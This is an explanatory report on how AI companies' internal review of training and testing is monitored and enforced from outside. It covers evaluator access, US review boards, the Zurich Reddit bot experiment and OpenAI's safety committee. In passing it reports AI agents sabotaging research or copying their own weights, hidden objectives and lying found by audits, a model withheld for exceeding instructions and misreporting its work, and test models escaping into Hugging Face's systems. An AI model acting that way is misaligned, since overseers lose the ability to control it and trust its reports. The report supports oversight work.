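# Outside monitoring and enforcement of AI companies' internal review of training and testing

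## What internal review, outside monitoring and enforcement are

Internal review is any process by which an organisation judges its own decisions about training, testing or releasing an AI model. An ethics board, a safety committee or an internal audit team can carry it out. Outside monitoring is the gathering of evidence about the same work by people the organisation does not employ. Enforcement is the power to impose a consequence, such as a fine, an order or a halt, when someone breaks a rule or a promise. AI companies rely mainly on internal review, and most of the debate about overseeing them is about how much outside monitoring and enforcement to add.

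In the United States, government inspectors work on site at nuclear plants with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies must send trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts these industries with AI, where most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system to outside users.

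### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research by an international group of experts, divides the development of such a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not adapted to any particular use.

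Post-training adapts the base model to a purpose. Developers train it further on chosen examples, or reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. They typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so testing is part of development as well as a check before release. They then combine the model with other software, such as filters and tools for web access, and deploy the resulting system.

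Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before the public knows the model exists. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from the evaluator Apollo Research, assumes that developers will use the most advanced future systems internally first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that companies already use new models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, and that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

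### Harm before release

Testing a product just before it goes on sale makes sense when the main danger is to the buyer, as with a car or a child's toy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' safety claims, describes three ways an AI model can be dangerous before release in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves can steal the model's weights. Employees can misuse a model that nobody outside the company knows about. An AI agent, which is a model that uses tools to pursue goals, may act on aims its developers never intended, such as by sabotaging research or copying its own weights off the company's machines. METR adds that this last danger could arise even during training. Stopping a training run does not remove the risk of theft, because the weights already exist.

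Internal versions of a model can also be more dangerous than the public one. Kwon and Casper describe companies using "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and giving internal systems permissions no customer would get, such as the ability to change experimental code or launch training runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model exposed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed, and the company then paused access.

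The public learned of that episode because OpenAI chose to publish it. Once a model is on sale, users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors look for faults. Internal use produces none of these signals, which Kwon and Casper point out creates a circular problem for regulators. They need information to know what to ask for, but only oversight could compel a company to provide it.

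### Standard, evidence, judgement, consequence

Oversight of a test needs four things, including a standard and evidence. Suppose a company has published a safety framework, a document that lists the severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them. The framework's standard is that if a model breaks into a simulated office network in more than 10% of attempts, employees may not use the model until the company has cut it off from the internet. Testers then run 20 attempts, and their logs provide the evidence that the model got in 7 times, or 35% of the time.

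The company's engineers object that in four of the seven successes a faulty setup had left a password in plain view. An outside auditor makes the judgement about whether those runs count. The auditor excludes them and still finds 3 successes in 16 runs, about 19%, which is above the threshold. The consequence then comes from a regulator, which orders the company to stop using the model until it has cut the connection, and fines it for each day of delay.

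Without the standard, the company can call 35% acceptable and nobody can show otherwise. Without the evidence, outsiders have only the company's word that the model passed and can't learn about the seven break-ins. If nobody has the job of judging, the dispute over the four runs can continue even when the threshold and the logs are public, and the company wins by default because its staff are still using the model. Without a consequence, employees keep using the model after the auditor publishes the 19%.

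A company can supply the first three of these by itself, and it usually has the best view of the facts, but its weakness is judgement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the conflict of interest a company faces when it decides whether its own system is too risky to release while also trying to move fast and win customers. It also says the company's safety teams can come under pressure to sign off early. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) raises the concern that internal auditors may go easy on colleagues because they do not want to be the ones slowing everyone down. Apollo Research sells outside auditing, so it has an interest in saying this, but the problem could arise without anyone acting in bad faith.

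Outsiders avoid much of that pressure, but the company runs the tests and holds the logs, so external monitoring depends on internal review having produced good records. It also depends on enforcement, because where no law gives outsiders a right to the records, they see only what the company agrees to show them.

### Evaluators, auditors and regulators

Outside evaluators, auditors and regulators have different roles, though news coverage often calls any outside test of an AI model an "audit". An outside evaluator is an independent organisation that tests models or reviews a company's safety claims. An auditor checks whether an organisation complies with a stated standard and reports the result. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information or impose penalties. In the invented case, an evaluator could run the 20 attempts and report 35% without comparing it to a threshold.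 An auditor would be needed to find that the company has broken its 10% limit, and a regulator to halt the model's use.

Brundage and colleagues, who propose a system of private auditors for frontier AI, divide the work further into verification and evaluation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. An audit may need both. It also needs agreed standards to check against, and those for frontier AI are still immature.

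A government body can be an evaluator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models for the US government through voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). A government office that tests by consent does not have a regulator's powers over the companies it tests.

An audit can examine a company's plans or practices instead of a model. Apollo Research distinguishes audits of a system's behaviour from audits of the training plan, the deployment plan, the company's security and its governance. A model might pass every behavioural test even though the company guards the model's weights poorly.

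### What outsiders can see

Specialists usually sort access to a model into three grades. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs, and white-box access covers all of its internals. Grey-box access falls between them, but papers use the term differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a partial view of the internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, without any view of the internals. It is therefore clearer to name the material that can be seen than to call the access grey-box.

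| What the outsider gets | What it can help to check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access: inputs and outputs only | Whether testers can get the model to do a particular dangerous thing | Whether better prompting would draw out more, or a rare trigger would set off some other behaviour |
| Raw reasoning text: the unedited steps a model writes on the way to an answer | Whether a low score reflects inability or a refusal; whether the steps contain signs of deception | Whether the written steps match the process that produced the answer |
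| Model internals: weights, the signals inside the network, the ability to retrain it | Whether the model has abilities or tendencies that its outputs conceal | How the company uses the model and who can reach it |
| Training data | What the model had a chance to learn; whether the company filtered out what it claims to have filtered | What the model did learn |
| Company records: test reports, logs, safeguard settings | Whether a published result matches the test behind it; whether safeguards were working | Events that nobody logged |
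| Staff interviews | How the company reached a decision and who objected | Technical claims, unless records back them up |

The difference between the first row and the later ones can affect what a team finds. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found a hidden objective in the model, while a team that could only send queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the training data, the comparison cannot show which one enabled it to find the objective.

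However, an auditor can sometimes learn more from extra queries than from access to a model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated audits by training small neural networks as auditors, varying their size, the number of queries they could use and their access to the target model's internals. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the internals in estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people. But that access was decisive for catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. In a third task, detecting lies by four language models, the auditor gained most from the first layer of internals available to it, and deeper access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. The first two tasks used small, purpose-built models very different from frontier systems, so the exact trade-offs probably won't carry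 over. The results still suggest that a company unwilling to open up a model's internals could sometimes offer more queries instead, but that this would be a poor substitute for some claims.

Company records range from bare assurances to full test reports and transcripts. Charnock and colleagues note one such assurance, a statement OpenAI once gave METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Full reports and transcripts would let an outsider spot a flawed method or a misleading result.

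Short testing periods limit what outside evaluators can do. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or re-run failed ones. Evaluators may also test a different version from the one the public gets, since a model can change a good deal in its last weeks of development. OpenAI, for example, gave outside testers early versions of GPT-5.

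No single party sees everything, even with generous access. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), internal teams see the most technical detail, while outside researchers and users notice behaviour that never appeared in controlled tests.

### Five questions about any arrangement

Arrangements for outside scrutiny differ mainly in who sets the scope, what the outsiders may see, who may publish, who pays, and what happens after a bad finding.

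The scope of an outside assessment limits which problems the assessors can find. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would assess its models and safeguards, but it said in a footnote that METR's work would be narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The article also reports that Apollo Research will spend four months working inside the company, but OpenAI will choose which of its staff the assessors may speak to. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Many AI researchers objected that the four assessors did not appear to have this level of access, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI,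 which is a reason to read its verdict with some care, though the terms of the assessments come from the parties' own announcements.

Companies and evaluators have fought hardest over publication. Companies often hold a redaction right, a contractual power to remove passages from an outsider's report before it appears. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports.

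A company may also be able to withdraw before there is anything to redact. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, along with raw reasoning text and much non-public information. None could veto the final report, but any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out.

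An outside evaluator's independence can be at risk even if it refuses companies' money. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies have given it access to models and free use of them, which it needs for its work. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with companies had affected the design of the exercise and its judgement about which redactions to resist.

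A bad finding may have no consequences. Hatheway argues that reviewing a model without any consequence is not meaningful oversight, and Apollo Research wrote in 2023 that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them. Pressure could also come from insurers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models, which would give developers a financial reason to undergo audits and pass them. But this incentive would be weaker than a government order, and it would do little to stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

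## Research ethics committees and the law behind them

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that decides whether a study on people is safe and ethical enough to go ahead. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, points out that people who want a review board for AI often suggest copying the IRB. Part of the appeal is that, in the United States, federal law requires the board's approval for many studies, and government inspectors can check the board's work.

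The US system of research ethics boards dates from a 1974 law, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress. Congress passed the law after the scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study, which the US Public Health Service began in 1932 and which enrolled hundreds of African American men. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men with the disease until the Associated Press reported on the study in 1972. The law required institutions that wanted federal health money for research on people to set up review boards. A set of regulations called the Common Rule, first adopted in 1991, now governs research that about 20 federal departments and agencies conduct or fund.

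### One application, step by step

Suppose a hospital team wants to test an experimental sleeping pill. The team first writes a protocol, which explains the purpose of the study, how the team will choose volunteers and obtain their consent, what it will do to the volunteers, and how it will keep their data confidential. The team sends the protocol to a board of at least five people, who must include a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the hospital. Members with a conflict of interest cannot review the study.

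Some research never reaches the full board. Anonymous surveys are exempt, and a single experienced member can approve certain studies whose risks are no greater than those of daily life. A majority of the members must meet to review a study of an experimental drug. They check that the team has kept the risks as low as possible, that the likely benefits justify those risks, that the choice of volunteers is fair, and that volunteers will know enough to decide whether to take part. In this case, they notice that all the volunteers are the lead researcher's students, who may find it hard to refuse, and that the consent form does not mention drowsiness the next morning.

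The board can approve the protocol, refuse it or require changes. In this case, it tells the team to recruit elsewhere and rewrite the form, then approves the study. The team must report unexpected problems during the study, and the board must review it again at least once a year. The federal regulation *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* (eCFR) also lets the board withdraw approval from research that breaks the board's requirements. If the team quietly doubles the dose, the board can stop the study without waiting for a regulator.

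Research on animals has a parallel system. After public outrage over animal experiments, Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act in 1966, and American institutions now review such work through Institutional Animal Care and Use Committees. Jordan counted 1,152 such committees in 2019. Animals cannot consent, so researchers must instead justify using them at all. They follow the three Rs: replace animals where another method would work, reduce the number used, and refine the procedures to limit suffering. Institutions also assure a federal office in writing that they will comply with the rules on animal care.

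### Registration, inspection and loss of funds

Two federal agencies oversee the boards that review human research. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) covers research that the Department of Health and Human Services conducts or supports. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers research on the products it regulates, such as drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for it. Boards that review either kind of research must register with the government.

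An institution that wants federal money for research on people must also file an assurance, in which it promises to follow the rules and names the board that will review its work. OHRP can suspend the assurance, which cuts off access to that money. It can also demand corrections or special reports. The FDA can bar a board from approving new studies, stop researchers from enrolling more volunteers, end ongoing studies where this is safe, and eventually disqualify the board.

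Inspectors have access that outside evaluators of AI models can get only by agreement. FDA inspectors visit in person, interview board members and staff, and read up to a year of meeting minutes and up to three protocols. OHRP sends a team of eight to ten, who examine the records of 30 to 50 studies and sit in on one or two board meetings. Federal regulations set the standard that both agencies apply, so a board cannot limit an inspection to the things it does well.

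### The undercover test

These powers did little to stop GAO investigators who set out to deceive the review system in 2008. Kutz (2009) told a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research* that they had invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device for healing women after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" products. The investigators sent the protocol to three real boards and falsely told one that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale.

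That board approved the study by seven votes to none. It asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level, but not for proof of the animal studies mentioned in the protocol. A search of the FDA's public database would have exposed the false claim about clearance. The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up, and a member of one called the proposal the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". GAO had picked boards with light initial paperwork, so one approval in three is not an estimate of how often boards fail, but a company looking for an easy board could choose the same way.

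The investigators also created a fake board, whose office was a mailbox, and advertised "Fast Approval!". Six real companies contacted it, and one sent materials for a trial involving invasive surgery. When the fake device company applied for a federal assurance and named the fake board as its reviewer, the health department approved the application. Three employees were handling about 600 registrations and assurance applications a month, and officials said they did not check whether the information was true. They argued that a later application for federal funds would probably expose a fraud. That would not help volunteers in a privately funded trial. One of the real boards said the assurance number had made the fake company look more credible.

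ProPublica's *Reports show weaknesses in oversight of clinical trials* identified the board that approved the device as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and later closed. OHRP responded more modestly, by adding a notice to its website that registration did not mean OHRP had assessed a board's competence.

### How often inspectors come

GAO examined the boards again in 2023 and counted the inspections completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2021. By then the United States had about 2,300 boards, more than half of them overseen by both agencies.

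| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Boards overseen (April 2021) | 1,481 | 2,149 |
| Inspections completed over 12 years | 1,599 | 88 |
| Average per year | About 133 | About 7 |
| Share inspected in a typical year | About 13% of organisations that run boards | Less than 1% of boards |
| Action against boards | Restrictions on 8 | No restrictions |

OHRP oversees 1,641 organisations, and at its average pace it would need more than two centuries to inspect each of them once. Only 29 of its 88 inspections were routine, and the rest followed allegations. The office had about 21 staff, three or four of whom worked on compliance. Its officials said that recent routine inspections had found no major systemic problems, but GAO pointed out that this could be because there had been so few. About half of the routine inspections did find that a board had broken a rule.

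Enforcement can stall even after a clear finding. A trial at 22 American sites between 2004 and 2009 gave premature babies either higher or lower levels of oxygen, within the accepted range. OHRP opened an inspection of the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, in 2011. Two years later it found that the consent forms had left out foreseeable risks, including a higher risk of death in the lower-oxygen group. It began compliance action, then paused it to write guidance on what counts as a foreseeable risk, which was still unfinished in January 2023.

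Neither agency had measured whether boards protect people. Inspectors check that a board follows the regulations, and nobody had a validated way to tell whether its decisions made research safer. The agencies have since convened experts to discuss possible measures, but GAO said they had adopted none by the time it closed that recommendation. In December 2025 OHRP still had not assessed whether it was doing enough inspections, and the health department said staff cuts would slow the work.

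Who pays for review also matters more now that independent boards do more of it. These boards, which have no tie to the organisations that conduct or sponsor research, reviewed 25% of studies of investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. They can earn more by reviewing more studies, so some policymakers worry about their rigour. The FDA later found that independent boards handled about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each of them at least once every five years. Inspecting every board that often would take more than 300 inspections a year, about three times as many as it does now.

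### Why most AI work falls outside the rules

A company that trains a general-purpose model with its own money usually needs no IRB. The Common Rule applies to federally supported research, though institutions can choose to apply it more widely, and the FDA's rules apply to research on the products it regulates. Even that surgical trial fell outside both sets of rules, because it was privately funded and used no FDA-regulated product, so GAO's fake board could have approved it without registering with anyone.

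Extending the law to privately funded research would solve only part of the problem. Boards protect a study's participants, but a test of whether a model can break into a computer network may have none, and the people at risk are outsiders. Under the Common Rule, boards weighing a study's risks should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge it produces. A board could therefore require a thorough consent form for the people who test a model without considering what would happen if someone stole the model.

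For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 practitioners in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. None considered institutional review boards (IRBs) sufficient for AI, and one reason was that companies generally don't have to use them. Eight described a separate internal board that reviewed algorithms, but three of those boards had no power to decide anything. Both boards in finance, a heavily regulated sector, had to approve models by consensus. The sample is too small to say how common either kind of board is.

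### The Zurich experiment

A study at the University of Zurich shows what can happen when an ethics committee can only advise. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used AI to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments. Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the team started with 34 accounts, lost 21 to bans that hid their posts, and published about 1,700 comments through the other 13. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A second AI guessed users' age, race and politics from their past posts to make the comments more persuasive. Its instructions falsely stated that the users had consented.

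A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan beforehand. A university spokesperson told 404 Media, in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The spokesperson said this advice was "not legally binding". The researchers said instead that the committee had approved their approach and accepted that asking for consent in advance was impractical. Both accounts may be partly true. The researchers admitted breaking the platform's rules and said the importance of the topic justified it.

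Nobody outside the team appears to have checked whether it followed the advice. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, who told them afterwards as a planned step in the study. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication was outside its remit. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers chose not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities beforehand. The data protection commissioner told SWI swissinfo.ch that it was unclear whether the university or the individual researchers were responsible for the work.

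In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said she would have required the moderators' permission and a debrief that let participants withdraw their data. The moderators say they would have refused permission, so making it a binding condition would probably have prevented the experiment in this form. Hurst also admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. Stopping that would have required someone who could read the comments as they appeared and halt the study.

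The experiment was unusual for AI research because it had obvious human subjects. OpenAI had also used material from the forum to test how persuasive its models were, but the moderators noted that the company worked from a downloaded copy and did not experiment on users without their consent. This approach avoids the harm that a traditional ethics board exists to prevent, but it does not settle what a company should do if it finds that its model is extremely persuasive.

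### Adapting the model to AI

Jordan proposes a dedicated committee for AI research. It would be modeled mainly on the institutional biosafety committee, which reviews work with recombinant DNA, and would borrow features from the boards that review human and animal research. Riskier projects would get more review. Biosafety is a sensible starting point because an accident in that field can hurt people who never agreed to take part in the research. Jordan also asks whether one committee could judge every kind of AI research, whether it should be local, national or international, and whether it should be able to stop a project. After Zurich, the question of stopping projects matters most. It also applies to the ethics boards that companies have tried setting up themselves.

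Under Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, researchers applying to participating grant programmes receive no money until they complete the review. They write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. Academics from several disciplines discuss the statement with them and can ask for changes. This way of enforcing the review would be hard to apply to a company that pays for its own research, because no outside funder has a grant to withhold.

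A more speculative idea is an "IRB for AIs", which would protect the models used in experiments. One argument for it is that some AI systems may turn out to have interests that matter morally, in which case experiments that deceive or distress them could be wrong. Another is that people may want to offer a deal to a future system whose goals conflict with ours, such as a reward for cooperating. The system would have little reason to believe the offer if researchers had a record of making false ones as tests.

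Consent is difficult to adapt to AI research because a model with a blanket right to refuse could decline the experiments that would reveal it was dangerous. One compromise is a refusal budget, under which a model could turn down a fixed share of experiments, perhaps 1%. This would work best if a few experiments accounted for most of the possible suffering and safety research could do without any particular experiment, but nobody knows whether either is true. The proposal also includes automated monitors that would look for signs of distress or a wish to stop, and alert a person who could pause the experiment. That person would work outside the experiment team, since the team has a reason to ignore anything that interrupts its work. If the scheme were only a voluntary company policy, outsiders would have no way to enforce it.

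### Delay and paperwork

Critics of review boards usually object that they slow research and add too much paperwork. This could affect AI developers more than most, because they go back and forth between training and testing. GAO's findings give the complaint some support. The failings the FDA cited most often in its formal letters to boards were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, and a board can keep thorough minutes and still approve a bad study.

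Defenders of review can answer that it need not treat every project alike. When federal agencies revised the Common Rule in 2017, they exempted more kinds of research and dropped repeat reviews for some low-risk studies. An AI company could similarly let one reviewer approve a minor update and have a full committee examine a training run that might produce a model with new hacking abilities.

Fast review is risky when researchers can choose who reviews them. Coast advertised its speed, and GAO's fake board attracted real companies partly by promising fast reviews. A tiered system also depends on who assigns studies to tiers. OHRP advises that researchers should not decide for themselves that their study is exempt. The equivalent rule at an AI company would bar the team that wants to start a training run from deciding that it is low-risk.

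## Ethics boards and safety committees at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

A company that sets up its own ethics board chooses the members, decides what they may review and can usually close the board when it likes. In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year and advise the company on subjects such as facial recognition. One was the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and more than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before the members had reviewed anything. The company said the council could not work as intended in the current environment and promised to find other ways to get outside opinions.

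*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes a board that lasted longer but also failed. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board, and nine of its 11 members resigned. The resignations embarrassed the company but left only two members to object to its next product.

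Other boards have lasted as a regular part of their companies' work. Microsoft's Aether committee advises the company's leaders on AI. A review committee at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, oversees its human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

### The board OpenAI shared with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that he had heard Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India in 2022, using the unreleased GPT-4, without the board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch.

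Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that some of them had used an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. The company also said that a predecessor of the board had approved its first public product based on GPT-4, in early 2023.

OpenAI's directors were apparently no better informed. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that during a six-hour board meeting nobody told them about the missing approval, and that one of them heard about it from an employee in the hallway afterwards. It also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

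Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes were working.

OpenAI rejects Toner's account. Bret Taylor, who became the board's chair after she left, answered that a law firm had reviewed the directors' November 2023 decision to fire Altman. The firm concluded that they had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. That conclusion is about why the directors fired Altman, so it doesn't contradict Toner's statements about what they knew.

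Altman's firing also showed the limits of the directors' power, although on paper they had the strongest sanction available inside the company. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members, so he was helping to review his own staff's decisions. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee had four members, all directors of OpenAI.

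This committee gained some outside backing because OpenAI wanted to change its corporate structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it proposed a change that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, had legal grounds to intervene.

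Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. In OpenAI's case that means everyone, as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) points out. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets. Neither power depends on a law about AI, and neither would apply to a company such as Microsoft, which no charity controls.

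After more than a year of review, both states agreed in October 2025 not to object to a revised plan. The nonprofit would control a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. In return, OpenAI accepted conditions, which the California Department of Justice (2025) set out in a signed memorandum. One condition requires the new company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when safety or security is at stake.

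Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the nonprofit's mission (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025). The coalition has since tracked whether OpenAI is complying, and the last column of the table relies mainly on its September review (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

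| Subject | Main terms | What is publicly known since |
|---|---|---|
| Power over releases | The committee can require safeguards, or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay |
| Approval of company decisions | A contract must give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security; California receives a copy | OpenAI has not published the contract |
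| The chair's independence | The chair cannot be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get | Kolter remains the chair |
| Other directors | Within a year, a second nonprofit director must stay off the company's board | OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026 |
| Meetings with California | Senior company staff must be available every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year | Nothing about their frequency or content |
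| Notice to California | 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or of the company's mission, among other things; advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority | No known event that would require the 21-day notice |
| Public reporting | The company must report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | No report by September 2026 |

The committee's authority covers the safety of "model development and deployment", but the memorandum mentions halting only releases. The committee's power to stop a dangerous training run or internal test might depend on the unpublished contract.

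California's rights to information are also limited. OpenAI must give the attorney general timely information about its operations before their regular meetings. But the attorney general's explicit rights to demand further documents and to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense cover only the events that require 21 days' notice, such as a sale of control. No clause entitles the attorney general to the committee's minutes or the test results it examined, or requires OpenAI to tell the state when the committee blocks a model.

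A court in San Francisco can settle disputes over the memorandum, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. These protections are stronger than those of a company policy, which executives can rewrite. However, a state can take OpenAI to court for ignoring the committee only if it finds out.

### What the committee has done

Shortly after the agreements, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had put safeguards in place (*Who is Zico Kolter?*, carried by The Independent). He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

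Some evidence came in May 2026, when Kolter testified in a lawsuit against Altman by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter said the company had not pushed back. The testimony is a substantive answer to Weissman, but the public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why. The agreements with two states had not required OpenAI to disclose the delays, which became public only through a private lawsuit.

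In September 2026 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told CBS News in a statement for *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of its instructions or for telling users what work it had done. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. The company had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before. These decisions are costly for a business and count in favour of internal review, but OpenAI did not make clear in its public explanation whether its safety committee had any part in them.

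Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the means to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public sign of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. Under the California agreement, the company must supply any staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides.

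The boards of OpenAI's nonprofit and its company are nearly the same. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the restructuring, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be on both sides of any dispute between the two.

### When the states came back

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. If nobody had, the committee, much like the directors in 2022, had authority over a decision it did not know anyone was making.

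California used its general investigative powers to seek information from OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the state had served the company with a subpoena in late September. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing the information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Delaware also issued a subpoena, as Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

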